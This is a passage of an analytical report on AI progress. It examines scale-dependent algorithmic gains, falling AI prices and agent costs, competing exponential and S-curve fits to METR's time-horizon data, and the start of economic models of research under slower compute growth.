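Replacing the 2017-style components with modern ones barely changes the exponent (0.089 against 0.093), and the choice of training method also had little effect. So the small improvements in the earlier table seem to give roughly the same benefit at any size, while the benefit of moving to transformers grows with the size of the run.

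A change in how developers divide their compute has a similar effect. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using extra compute mostly for larger models, with model size growing as C^0.73 and training text as only C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute wasted by following the older advice. The waste is almost nothing at 10¹⁸ operations, so few people could have noticed the mistake in a small experiment, but a developer following that advice uses about 3.4 times as much compute as necessary at 10²² operations and about 7 times as much at 10²³. This part of the reconstruction is less certain because nobody knows how many developers followed the 2020 advice.

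For a notable 2023 model trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, the researchers calculate a 3,360-fold total gain over an LSTM. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance of model size and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers use logarithms to calculate each one's share. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain. Better data, many untested small inventions, or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

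### What happens if compute stops growing

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as training runs get larger, even if nobody invents anything else. If compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, as the researchers assume, the formula above implies that the advantage rises by nearly 60% a year. In a regression that assumes steady yearly progress, this rise would look like a continuing flow of new algorithms.

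If compute then stopped at 10²² operations, the advantage would stay at about 1,290. If companies froze their spending but better chips still added 49% to compute each year, the advantage would grow by about 14% a year. The table in the first section assumes that algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every year while compute stays constant. That is too optimistic if the doubling rate comes from a period of rapid compute growth.

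Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models with two baselines. Measured against LSTMs, the models become about 63% more efficient each year. Measured against ordinary transformers of the same generation, they stay twice as efficient from year to year, so the measured growth is zero. The transformer baseline is more useful for predicting the next few years, because no leading developer would otherwise be training an LSTM. A forecaster who counts growth in compute and then adds 63% a year for algorithms would count part of the growth twice.

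Less compute could also slow the search for new algorithms. A scale-dependent invention may show little benefit in a small test, or even make a small model worse, so researchers who can't run large tests may reject it.

Users with little computing power have gained much less from past inventions. The researchers estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give.

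### Weaknesses in the experiments

The main weakness is that the experiments used much smaller models than the ones people care about. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 estimate is for a training run with about 65,000 times as many operations. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes the 22,000-fold estimate from published models, so the experiments can't rule it out. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout the range, so their importance is a safer conclusion than the 3,360-fold figure.

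The result also depends on whether the LSTMs were as good as they could be. The researchers made some effort to be fair to them. They switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because doing so cut an LSTM's error from 6.5 to 5.9 in a test. They used one layer because two did worse at every size. But developers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, and hardly anybody has done the same for LSTMs. The same paper notes that researchers long thought SGD, an older training method, was far worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with better settings. Better settings could help large LSTMs too, and might change the exponent.

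A 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with size than LSTMs do, but several studies of other designs and training methods found little change in scaling exponents.

The experiments don't measure the effect of data quality, because every model was trained on the same collection of web text. A tenfold gain in efficiency has been claimed for one 2024 dataset, although most older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author argued that most recent progress in this kind of training comes from data. If they are right, the experiments may describe the years up to 2023 fairly well but the present much less well.

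They also leave out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though these models cost more to run. No comparable experiment shows whether that gain grows with compute.

### Replies and newer estimates

In August 2026, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argued that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated how much of the progress depends on scale in their experiments. They count mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, but one later study puts the gain at 7-fold for 10²² operations and another at 20-fold for 10²⁰. Both later studies found that the gain grows with compute, though they disagree about how fast.

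Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that DeepSeek's most effective improvements also work best at scale, even though the Chinese company became known for training strong models with comparatively little compute. DeepSeek had less compute than its largest rivals, but still far more than a small laboratory could afford.

Forethought also tried to estimate progress with compute held constant. An earlier version of the experiments implied a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but only a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. At constant compute, efficiency would double about every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of that smaller gain came from the transformer, so without another invention of that size, the doubling time would be much longer.

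However, a halt in compute growth might not slow algorithmic progress as much as these figures suggest. Forethought points out that larger experiments may let researchers find useful algorithms that nobody could have found before, and researchers who had only just gained access to this scale would still have many left to discover. In that case, the history of small models would be a poor guide to how many remain. This is possible, but no measurement supports it, whereas the slower rate at constant compute at least comes from an experiment.

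Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale as well. It needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level. Other gains may shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering out poor training data helps small runs, but that not filtering at all is better with enough compute.

Some recent estimates are much higher than those for prediction error. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability may fall 60-fold a year. Commenters questioned how much a few unusual models affected the result. At three capability levels without those models, the fall was 16- to 26-fold a year. The analysis also leaves out many commercial models because the amount of compute they used isn't public.

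Catching up is easier than reaching a level first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, whose training compute isn't counted in the small model's total. The training compute that followers need can therefore fall 20-fold a year even if algorithmic progress at the frontier is much slower. Only the frontier rate helps to answer whether the best models will keep improving.

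### Falling prices

Price data cover some of what the training experiments leave out, including reasoning models and the cost of running them. *The plunging price of thought* (2026), an Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. The report uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science, chess and other puzzles, and takes the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. As Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains, the cost depends on both the price of each token and the number of tokens a model uses, so a model with cheap tokens has no advantage if it needs far more of them.

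In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the price of achieving a particular score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. This was much faster than the average rate, at which prices would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

Prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score. The initial rate averages 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but two years later it has slowed to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. One possible reason is that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, though the report doesn't test this. Costs can also fall unevenly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according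 to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

A 13-fold fall in price reflects more than better algorithms. If cheaper chips contributed about 1.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's figures for chip prices, a factor of nearly nine is left. This includes better algorithms, smaller models that learned from larger ones, and changes in profit margins. Some companies may be selling below cost. Developers also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which lowers the price of reaching a given score without lowering the price of other work as much.

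Other studies give different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites a study by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of solving competition mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Prices have clearly fallen quickly, but the rate depends heavily on the test and the averaging method.

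### The rising cost of the longest tasks

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord looks at the hardest work agents can do. He notes that METR's time horizons leave out cost. METR gives each agent enough compute for its performance to stop improving, even if the last improvements are very expensive.

He proposed an hourly cost, which is the price of running an agent on a task at the agent's time horizon divided by the hours a skilled person would need for that task. Using a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results, he found the point at which each agent was cheapest per hour. These rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

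Agents became much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4's hourly cost rose from 40 cents to $13. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On tasks near its time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as a human engineer, and failed half the time.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable spending on compute. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because he had only a handful of models and didn't plot their costs against their release dates, so he hadn't directly measured a change over time. He also suspected that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were several times too high, because they were estimates based on an older model.

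Ord's argument is nevertheless compatible with a rapid fall in prices, because Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed level of performance, while he tracks a level that keeps rising. Suppose the longest task an agent can manage today takes a person two hours and costs $100 to run, or $50 an hour. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, the same task will then cost about $8. By then the best agent can manage an eight-hour task, but this costs $800, or $100 an hour, which is double the earlier hourly cost. These figures are invented, apart from the 13-fold fall. Training costs diverge in the same way. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that matching an old model keeps getting cheaper, while training the leading ones keeps getting more expensive.

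Ord himself expected the cost of any particular task to fall over time. If an agent can do a job but costs ten times too much, it would become affordable in about 11 months if prices fell 13-fold a year, or in about 18 months at the slower rate of 4.7-fold. With either delay, practical use would lag behind the time-horizon trend but keep growing. But Epoch AI's prices come from short questions and puzzles, and nobody has shown that the cost of day-long tasks falls as quickly.

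## Fitting exponentials and S-curves to capability data

Forecasters extend the time-horizon trend, whose costs Ord examined, more often than any other. METR draws it as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and extending that line gives a date when AI should manage a week's work, or a month's. Several researchers have tried to determine whether another curve would fit the same points just as well.

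### How METR draws the line

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They used 170 tasks, ranging from 66 small software tasks to machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. For most tasks, METR paid professionals to do the work and took the geometric mean of the successful professionals' times. Each model attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

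Next comes a separate logistic curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes people, p is the model's chance of completing it, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. With a horizon of one hour and β equal to 1, the model would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

Finally, METR takes the models that were the best available when they came out and runs a straight line through the logarithms of their horizons:

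log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is 0.69/b. For models from 2019 to early 2025 it was about seven months, and the line explained 98% of the variation in the logarithms. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic trends, and both fitted much worse.

In January, METR (2026) released a revised version called Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The choice of starting year turned out to matter a great deal:

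| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

(METR didn't retest the oldest models, so the 2019 row uses their original scores in both columns.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, requires another 7.4 doublings, which would take four years at 196 days per doubling and less than two years at 89. So people who agree that the trend is exponential can still disagree by years about when it will reach a given point.

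Revising the tasks also made the trend since 2023 steeper, although the models had not changed. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions that METR retested fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the revised set an improvement but admits it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

### Measurements near the top of the test

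The tasks are too easy to measure the newest models well. The first five rows below come from METR's January revision. The estimate and interval for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
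|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

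To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the upper end of its range is poorly constrained. The long tasks are also the least reliable, because METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR states on its measurements page that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

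METR's David Rein stressed that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was "extremely noisy". *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded from this that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. That was reasonable for one model in April, but the evidence for a faster trend since 2024 doesn't depend on Opus 4.6. METR had already found that trend in January, before the model came out.

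Forecasters who expected exponential growth also underestimated progress. In mid-January Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half of her 24-hour figure within weeks, and she wrote in March that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks in METR's November update and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, which cited MIT Technology Review.

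### Why early data can't show a ceiling

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and initially doubles in each period. If it has a ceiling of 1,000, its value after n periods is

X = 1,000 / (1 + 999/2ⁿ)

The table compares this with growth that has a higher ceiling and growth that has none:

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
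| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

The lower ceiling reduces the value by 3% after five periods and by 11% after seven. METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from two hours to eight, a factor of four, so an 11% difference could not be detected in a single measurement. A trend fitted to many models is more precise than any single measurement, partly because the models all attempt the same tasks and so share some of the error. But the bend would appear first in the newest models, which have the noisiest measurements.

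The problem is harder in practice than the table suggests, because a forecaster doesn't know the true starting value or growth rate in advance and has to estimate both from the same data. An exponential with a doubling time only 2.5% longer would also reach 114 after seven periods, so the data would show almost no sign of the ceiling.

Even at the inflection point, after ten periods, the evidence for an S-curve is easy to miss. The S-curve is then at about half the value of the exponential, or one doubling behind. At METR's recent rates, one doubling takes three or four months, and a delay of that length could just mean that a company postponed a release.

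For this reason, and because it has seen no slowdown so far, METR doesn't fit a logistic trend. It is reasonable not to estimate a ceiling when no bend is visible, but the ceiling could still be close, since the data points would look nearly the same if it were.

### An S-curve that bent in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted the S-curve anyway. They work at the University of Pennsylvania and published the note in February. They took METR's original estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

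h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where d is the release date and γ the ceiling. The best fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR's original paper had reported that a sigmoid fitted to its data would bend only far in the future.

They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between each model's fitted and measured horizon. The S-curve scored 27 and METR's exponential scored 340. Horizons are in minutes, so the typical error (the square root of the score) was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential.

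That result depends on measuring errors in minutes. GPT-3.5 has a horizon of about 30 seconds, so a curve that put it at four minutes would be wrong by a factor of eight but add only 0.8 to the average squared error over 15 models. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, would add 20. In logarithms, the eightfold error is 22 times as large as the 10% error. A fit in minutes therefore mostly describes the last few models, and even large proportional errors in the years before 2024 barely affect its score.

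The S-curve misses the early years badly. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which is June 2025 here. The nearest measurements to that date were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the ceiling must be around 200 to 220 minutes. A curve with that ceiling that also passes close to 173 minutes in November 2025 puts GPT-4 at less than half a minute, but METR had measured it at more than five minutes.

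Ge and colleagues scored METR's line on its errors in minutes, although METR had fitted it to minimise errors in logarithms. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also point out that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it, because there were too few models to hold any back.

Neither way of counting errors is simply right. Someone who wants to know what AI will do next year may care more about the latest models than about GPT-2, and a straight line fitted to seven years of log-scaled data could hide a recent change in the growth rate. But a forecast that depends so heavily on five or six points will change when the next one is added.

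### What later models scored

METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the original tasks in December 2025, which was above the ceiling. That model wasn't in the sample, and its interval (110 to 1,268 minutes) was wide enough to include the ceiling. Later models scored higher, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

METR measured the newer models on the revised tasks, so the curve's ceiling needs correcting before the comparison. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about five and a half hours. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours, so that model alone doesn't quite rule out the corrected ceiling, but the lower end for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours. The single S-curve had therefore failed by the spring. Scott Alexander used this forecast as his example from early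 2026 of a turning point predicted too soon.

METR's original exponential also gave a forecast that was much too low, though the S-curve's error was larger. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives a little over four hours for March 2026, or nearly seven with the same 55% correction. The 89-day doubling time does better. From Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, it gives about 12 and a half hours by mid-March, well inside the interval for Mythos Preview.

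### Base models multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation of why growth had looked exponential. In their account, larger models and more training text drove the early gains, which had begun to level off by late 2024. Developers then started training models to reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and a second technology took over from the first. They write this as

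horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve over time. For a model without reasoning, the bracket is 1. Multiplying makes sense here, because reasoning is worth little in a weak model and a lot in a strong one.

Fitted to METR's results, the base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. This model therefore puts the main slowdown a year later than the single S-curve in the same note does. Once the reasoning curve is halfway up, the term in brackets can grow by less than one more doubling. Any growth beyond that has to come from the base curve, which by then is well past its own inflection point.

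Ge and colleagues also tried other shapes for the two parts. S-curves gave a squared error of 204, flexible curves called splines gave 512, and exponentials gave 2,875. The team read this as support for S-curves over exponentials, but the 2,875 is weak evidence about whether growth is exponential. The two-part models were fitted to the success or failure of individual runs and then scored on something else. That mismatch is why the exponential version had about eight times the error of METR's own curve, which scored 340, even though it can nearly reproduce that curve when reasoning contributes almost nothing.

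They also prove a theorem about what happens when several technologies multiply. Suppose there are k of them, each following the same S-curve, with inflection points spaced α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Before the first inflection point, f grows in proportion to e^(kx), which is exponential. After the last one it levels off. In between, it is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

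How fast f grows is easier to see from the growth rate of its logarithm, which is a sum with one term per technology:

growth rate = σ(α − x) + σ(2α − x) + … + σ(kα − x)

Each term starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as its technology passes its inflection point. With three technologies and inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate is about 3 at time 0, 2 at time 6, 1 at time 10 and 0.1 at time 14. Growth therefore slows in steps long before it stops, and only new technologies could keep the growth rate steady.

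In this formula the growth rate can never rise, because every term only falls. But growth in METR's data sped up, with a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period and 89 days since 2024. The theorem assumes that every technology is present and growing from the start, whereas reasoning arrived late and added to existing growth. Because the regression model does allow for late arrivals, the proof supports the forecast less than its place in the note suggests.

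These problems don't refute the underlying idea, which resembles Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, except that Kurzweil assumes another curve will follow and Ge and colleagues don't. Gains from reasoning could also plausibly slow. Developers began by spending a small share of their compute on reasoning training, so they could multiply it quickly. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total compute does.

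The two-part model remains harder to refute than the single S-curve because its forecast diverges from METR's original exponential only after about July 2026. Both forecasts were too low by March because reasoning raised the models' capabilities more than predicted, but the gains could still level off. METR's November finding of continued exponential progress on some tasks counts against a plateau in 2026. Everything measured so far would fit a higher ceiling with a later inflection point, or an even later one. Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. Their warning about fragility holds up quite well, since their own forecast also proved fragile.

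### Four curves with the same fit

A better comparison would fit every curve to the same data by the same method. Jonas Moss did this in February 2026 in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using a type of statistical model also used for school examinations. It estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together from the record of successes and failures. Two tasks that each take people an hour can then differ in difficulty, which METR's original model doesn't allow.

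Moss let ability follow four different shapes over time. A straight line means that horizons grow exponentially. He also tried a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. Their scores for predicting held-out results were nearly the same, and so were their errors in estimating the chance of success. Their forecasts were very different:

| Ability over time | 50% success on month-long tasks | 50% success on 125-year tasks |
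|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

(The 125 years is a threshold from forecasts of when AI could fully automate coding.)

Moss also fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a specific date. The estimated date hardly moved from whatever he had assumed at the start, so METR's data contained practically no information about it. Anyone who finds a singularity by extrapolating time horizons has therefore already assumed it. The same is true of a ceiling, which is why the S-curve could fit the data as well as the other curves while giving such a different forecast.

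The recent trend is still fairly well known. Under the straight-line model, the doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's figure for the period since 2023. The power-law model allowed growth to either speed up or slow down, and the data favoured speeding up.

Moss's other claim, that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, led to a useful argument. He distinguished a task of typical difficulty for its length from one chosen at random. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, a 99% chance on the half of real tasks that are much easier, and a 17% chance on the half that are much harder. It would then succeed on only 58% of randomly chosen tasks. At a 50% standard, the easy and hard tasks balance out, so the success rate is the same for typical and random tasks.

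A METR researcher replied that METR's method never calculates an average difficulty for each length, so its 80% horizons are already closer to the random-task version. Moss conceded that he had described METR's method wrongly, but his estimate for the latest model in his analysis was still about 5 minutes, compared with 42 in METR's. A statistician who works with METR got results twice METR's from a similar Bayesian model. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the guessed task times as real differences in difficulty. As far as anyone remembered, only about 60% of such guesses came within a factor of three of the measured times.

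Three competent analyses of much the same data differ more than tenfold in their estimates of the length of task an AI can complete 80% of the time, but they nearly agree on how fast that length is growing.

### Errors in the human times

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, shows the same pattern. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, though it may come from only one or two people, or from an estimate if nobody succeeded. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

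If every estimate of how long a task takes humans is too long by a factor of two, every time horizon is too long by the same factor, and the whole line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. The error distorts the doubling time only if that factor grows or shrinks with the length of the task.

ErnestScribbler names one error that might make METR's trend line understate growth. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, they would have finished those tasks sooner than the people who did the easy ones would have, so the long tasks would look shorter than they should. Checking this requires data on individual testers that METR hasn't published.

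Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the testers more generally, calling them a very small and biased sample drawn from METR's peers. He also argues that the tasks are contrived, because few penalise mistakes or limit resources and none involve other people or agents. These are good reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work. They would affect the trend only if the unrealistic features mattered more or less as tasks got longer, which is quite possible, since long office projects usually involve more people than short ones.

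Fithian and Drew Nguyen found an error that does vary with task length. METR assumed that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Fithian and Nguyen instead used a flexible curve, shared by all the AI models. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. To check that this wasn't overfitting, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both versions of their statistical model beat a standard one on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried.

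A small real improvement can carry a model across the flat stretch and make its horizon jump. GPT-4 entered the stretch in 2023, and o1 was past it by the end of 2024, with a horizon of about 40 minutes. This might explain some of the apparent speed-up in those years, but it can't explain the later growth, which all happened above the flat stretch. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months.

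Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their estimates don't use release dates, so their method doesn't build in the straight line. When they plotted each system's abstract ability score instead of its horizon and rescaled it, the result nearly matched METR's chart. But they see no reason why the current relationship between task length and difficulty should hold for longer tasks. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, horizons will jump, and if they are much more difficult, growth in horizons will slow. Neither change would necessarily mean that the pace of AI research had changed.

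Their work also shows that METR's repeated runs provide less information than independent runs would. If the runs were independent, an AI's attempts at a given task would have all succeeded or all failed about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. A sixth attempt at a task therefore adds little to the first, and better estimates require writing more tasks.

### Testing curves on later models

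All the fits by Ge and colleagues were retrospective. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead simulated forecasting by fitting eight curves to the early part of a series, predicting the next months, adding one more observation and repeating the process. The main test was the average prediction error over the following six months.

Epoch AI fitted trends to four measures of capability from 2022 or 2023 onward: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress had sped up on the first three. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

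A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would be hard to detect. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The speed-up may be smaller in other areas.

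This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, and it counts against the view that progress was already slowing in 2025. It can't rule out an S-curve, because none of the eight candidate curves has a ceiling. They range from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite, and only two, the pair of lines and the line with a single break, could show a slowdown.

The winning pair of lines also relies on hindsight, because nobody fitting curves in early 2024 could have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models, which didn't exist yet. Epoch AI agrees with Ge and colleagues that a new technology arrived and progress sped up, but they disagree about how long the new line will stay straight, and testing on past data can't settle that. Someone with no view about the causes could fall back on Lindy's law, though its inputs are arbitrary.

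### The vertical axis

As the *Rosetta Stone* results showed, the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Imagine an AI that gains one point a year on a capability index. Suppose that its score on one test follows the logistic formula, and that each point on the index quadruples its time horizon. All the numbers here are invented:

| Year | Index | Test score | Time horizon |
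|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 1 minute |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | 27% | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.1 hours |
| 4 | 4 | 73% | 4.3 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 17 hours |
| 6 | 6 | 95% | 68 hours |

The index rises in a straight line, the score follows an S-curve with its inflection point in year 3, and the horizon grows exponentially. All three measure the same AI, so a newspaper could accurately report steady progress, a plateau or explosive growth, depending on which measure it used.

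Epoch AI's index of results on the WeirdML benchmark rises in a straight line. *WeirdML Time Horizons* expresses performance on the same benchmark in human working time and finds an exponential that doubles about every five months, though the exact rate is doubtful because a language model estimated the human times. The two findings are consistent because the index behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon.

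Unlike a test score, a time horizon has no built-in maximum, so it is better for detecting a real slowdown. In practice, however, the available tasks limit how long a horizon can be measured reliably. The longest in METR's 2026 set took people about 30 hours, and a model that solved every task would get no reliable score. If METR had stopped adding tasks, its measurements would eventually have flattened into an S-curve even if the models had kept improving.

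Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem has no solution because, unlike a thermometer, no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is an example. The objection is strong against claims that "intelligence" is growing exponentially. It is weaker against claims about hours, because hours are equal units and METR's trend is only an increase in the length of tasks AI completes. Forecasts stated in hours can also be tested, and several were wrong.

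In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that METR had built its tasks with great care but objected to the graph's axis, because he considers grading AI by human working time and a 50% success rate a flawed premise. He was particularly scornful of people who concluded from the graph that AI would soon do a reasonable job on most messy tasks longer than an hour, and he criticized METR for leaving the paper's careful qualifications out of its blog and tweets.

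His complaint about the 50% success rate is fair as a point about usefulness. A worker who failed at half their jobs would soon be fired, unless the work was quick to check and easy to redo. AI's work sometimes meets both conditions, especially in programming, where tests catch many of the failures.

The demand for higher reliability is a weaker argument against the trend, because a higher standard shortens the time horizons but leaves their growth rate much the same. In METR's logistic formula, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon, so if β stays constant, both double at the same rate. METR reports that the two trends are very similar. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, about an eighth of its 50% horizon.

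Many uses need a success rate above 80%, but METR has no trend for higher rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but nobody has tested that. Horizon lengths are also uncertain outside the benchmark, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts agents' success rate at 46% on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

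## Economic models of software progress when hardware growth slows

To estimate how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly, economists model research as a process that turns people, chips and existing knowledge into better algorithms, then ask what happens when one of these inputs stops growing. Capability curves can't show the size of that slowdown, because compute grew quickly throughout the years they cover.

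### The research equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, R is the research input (researchers, compute for experiments, or both) and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, research needs four times the input to go twice as fast. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

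growth rate of A = δ · R^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the research input stays the same, the growth rate halves every time algorithms become twice as efficient.

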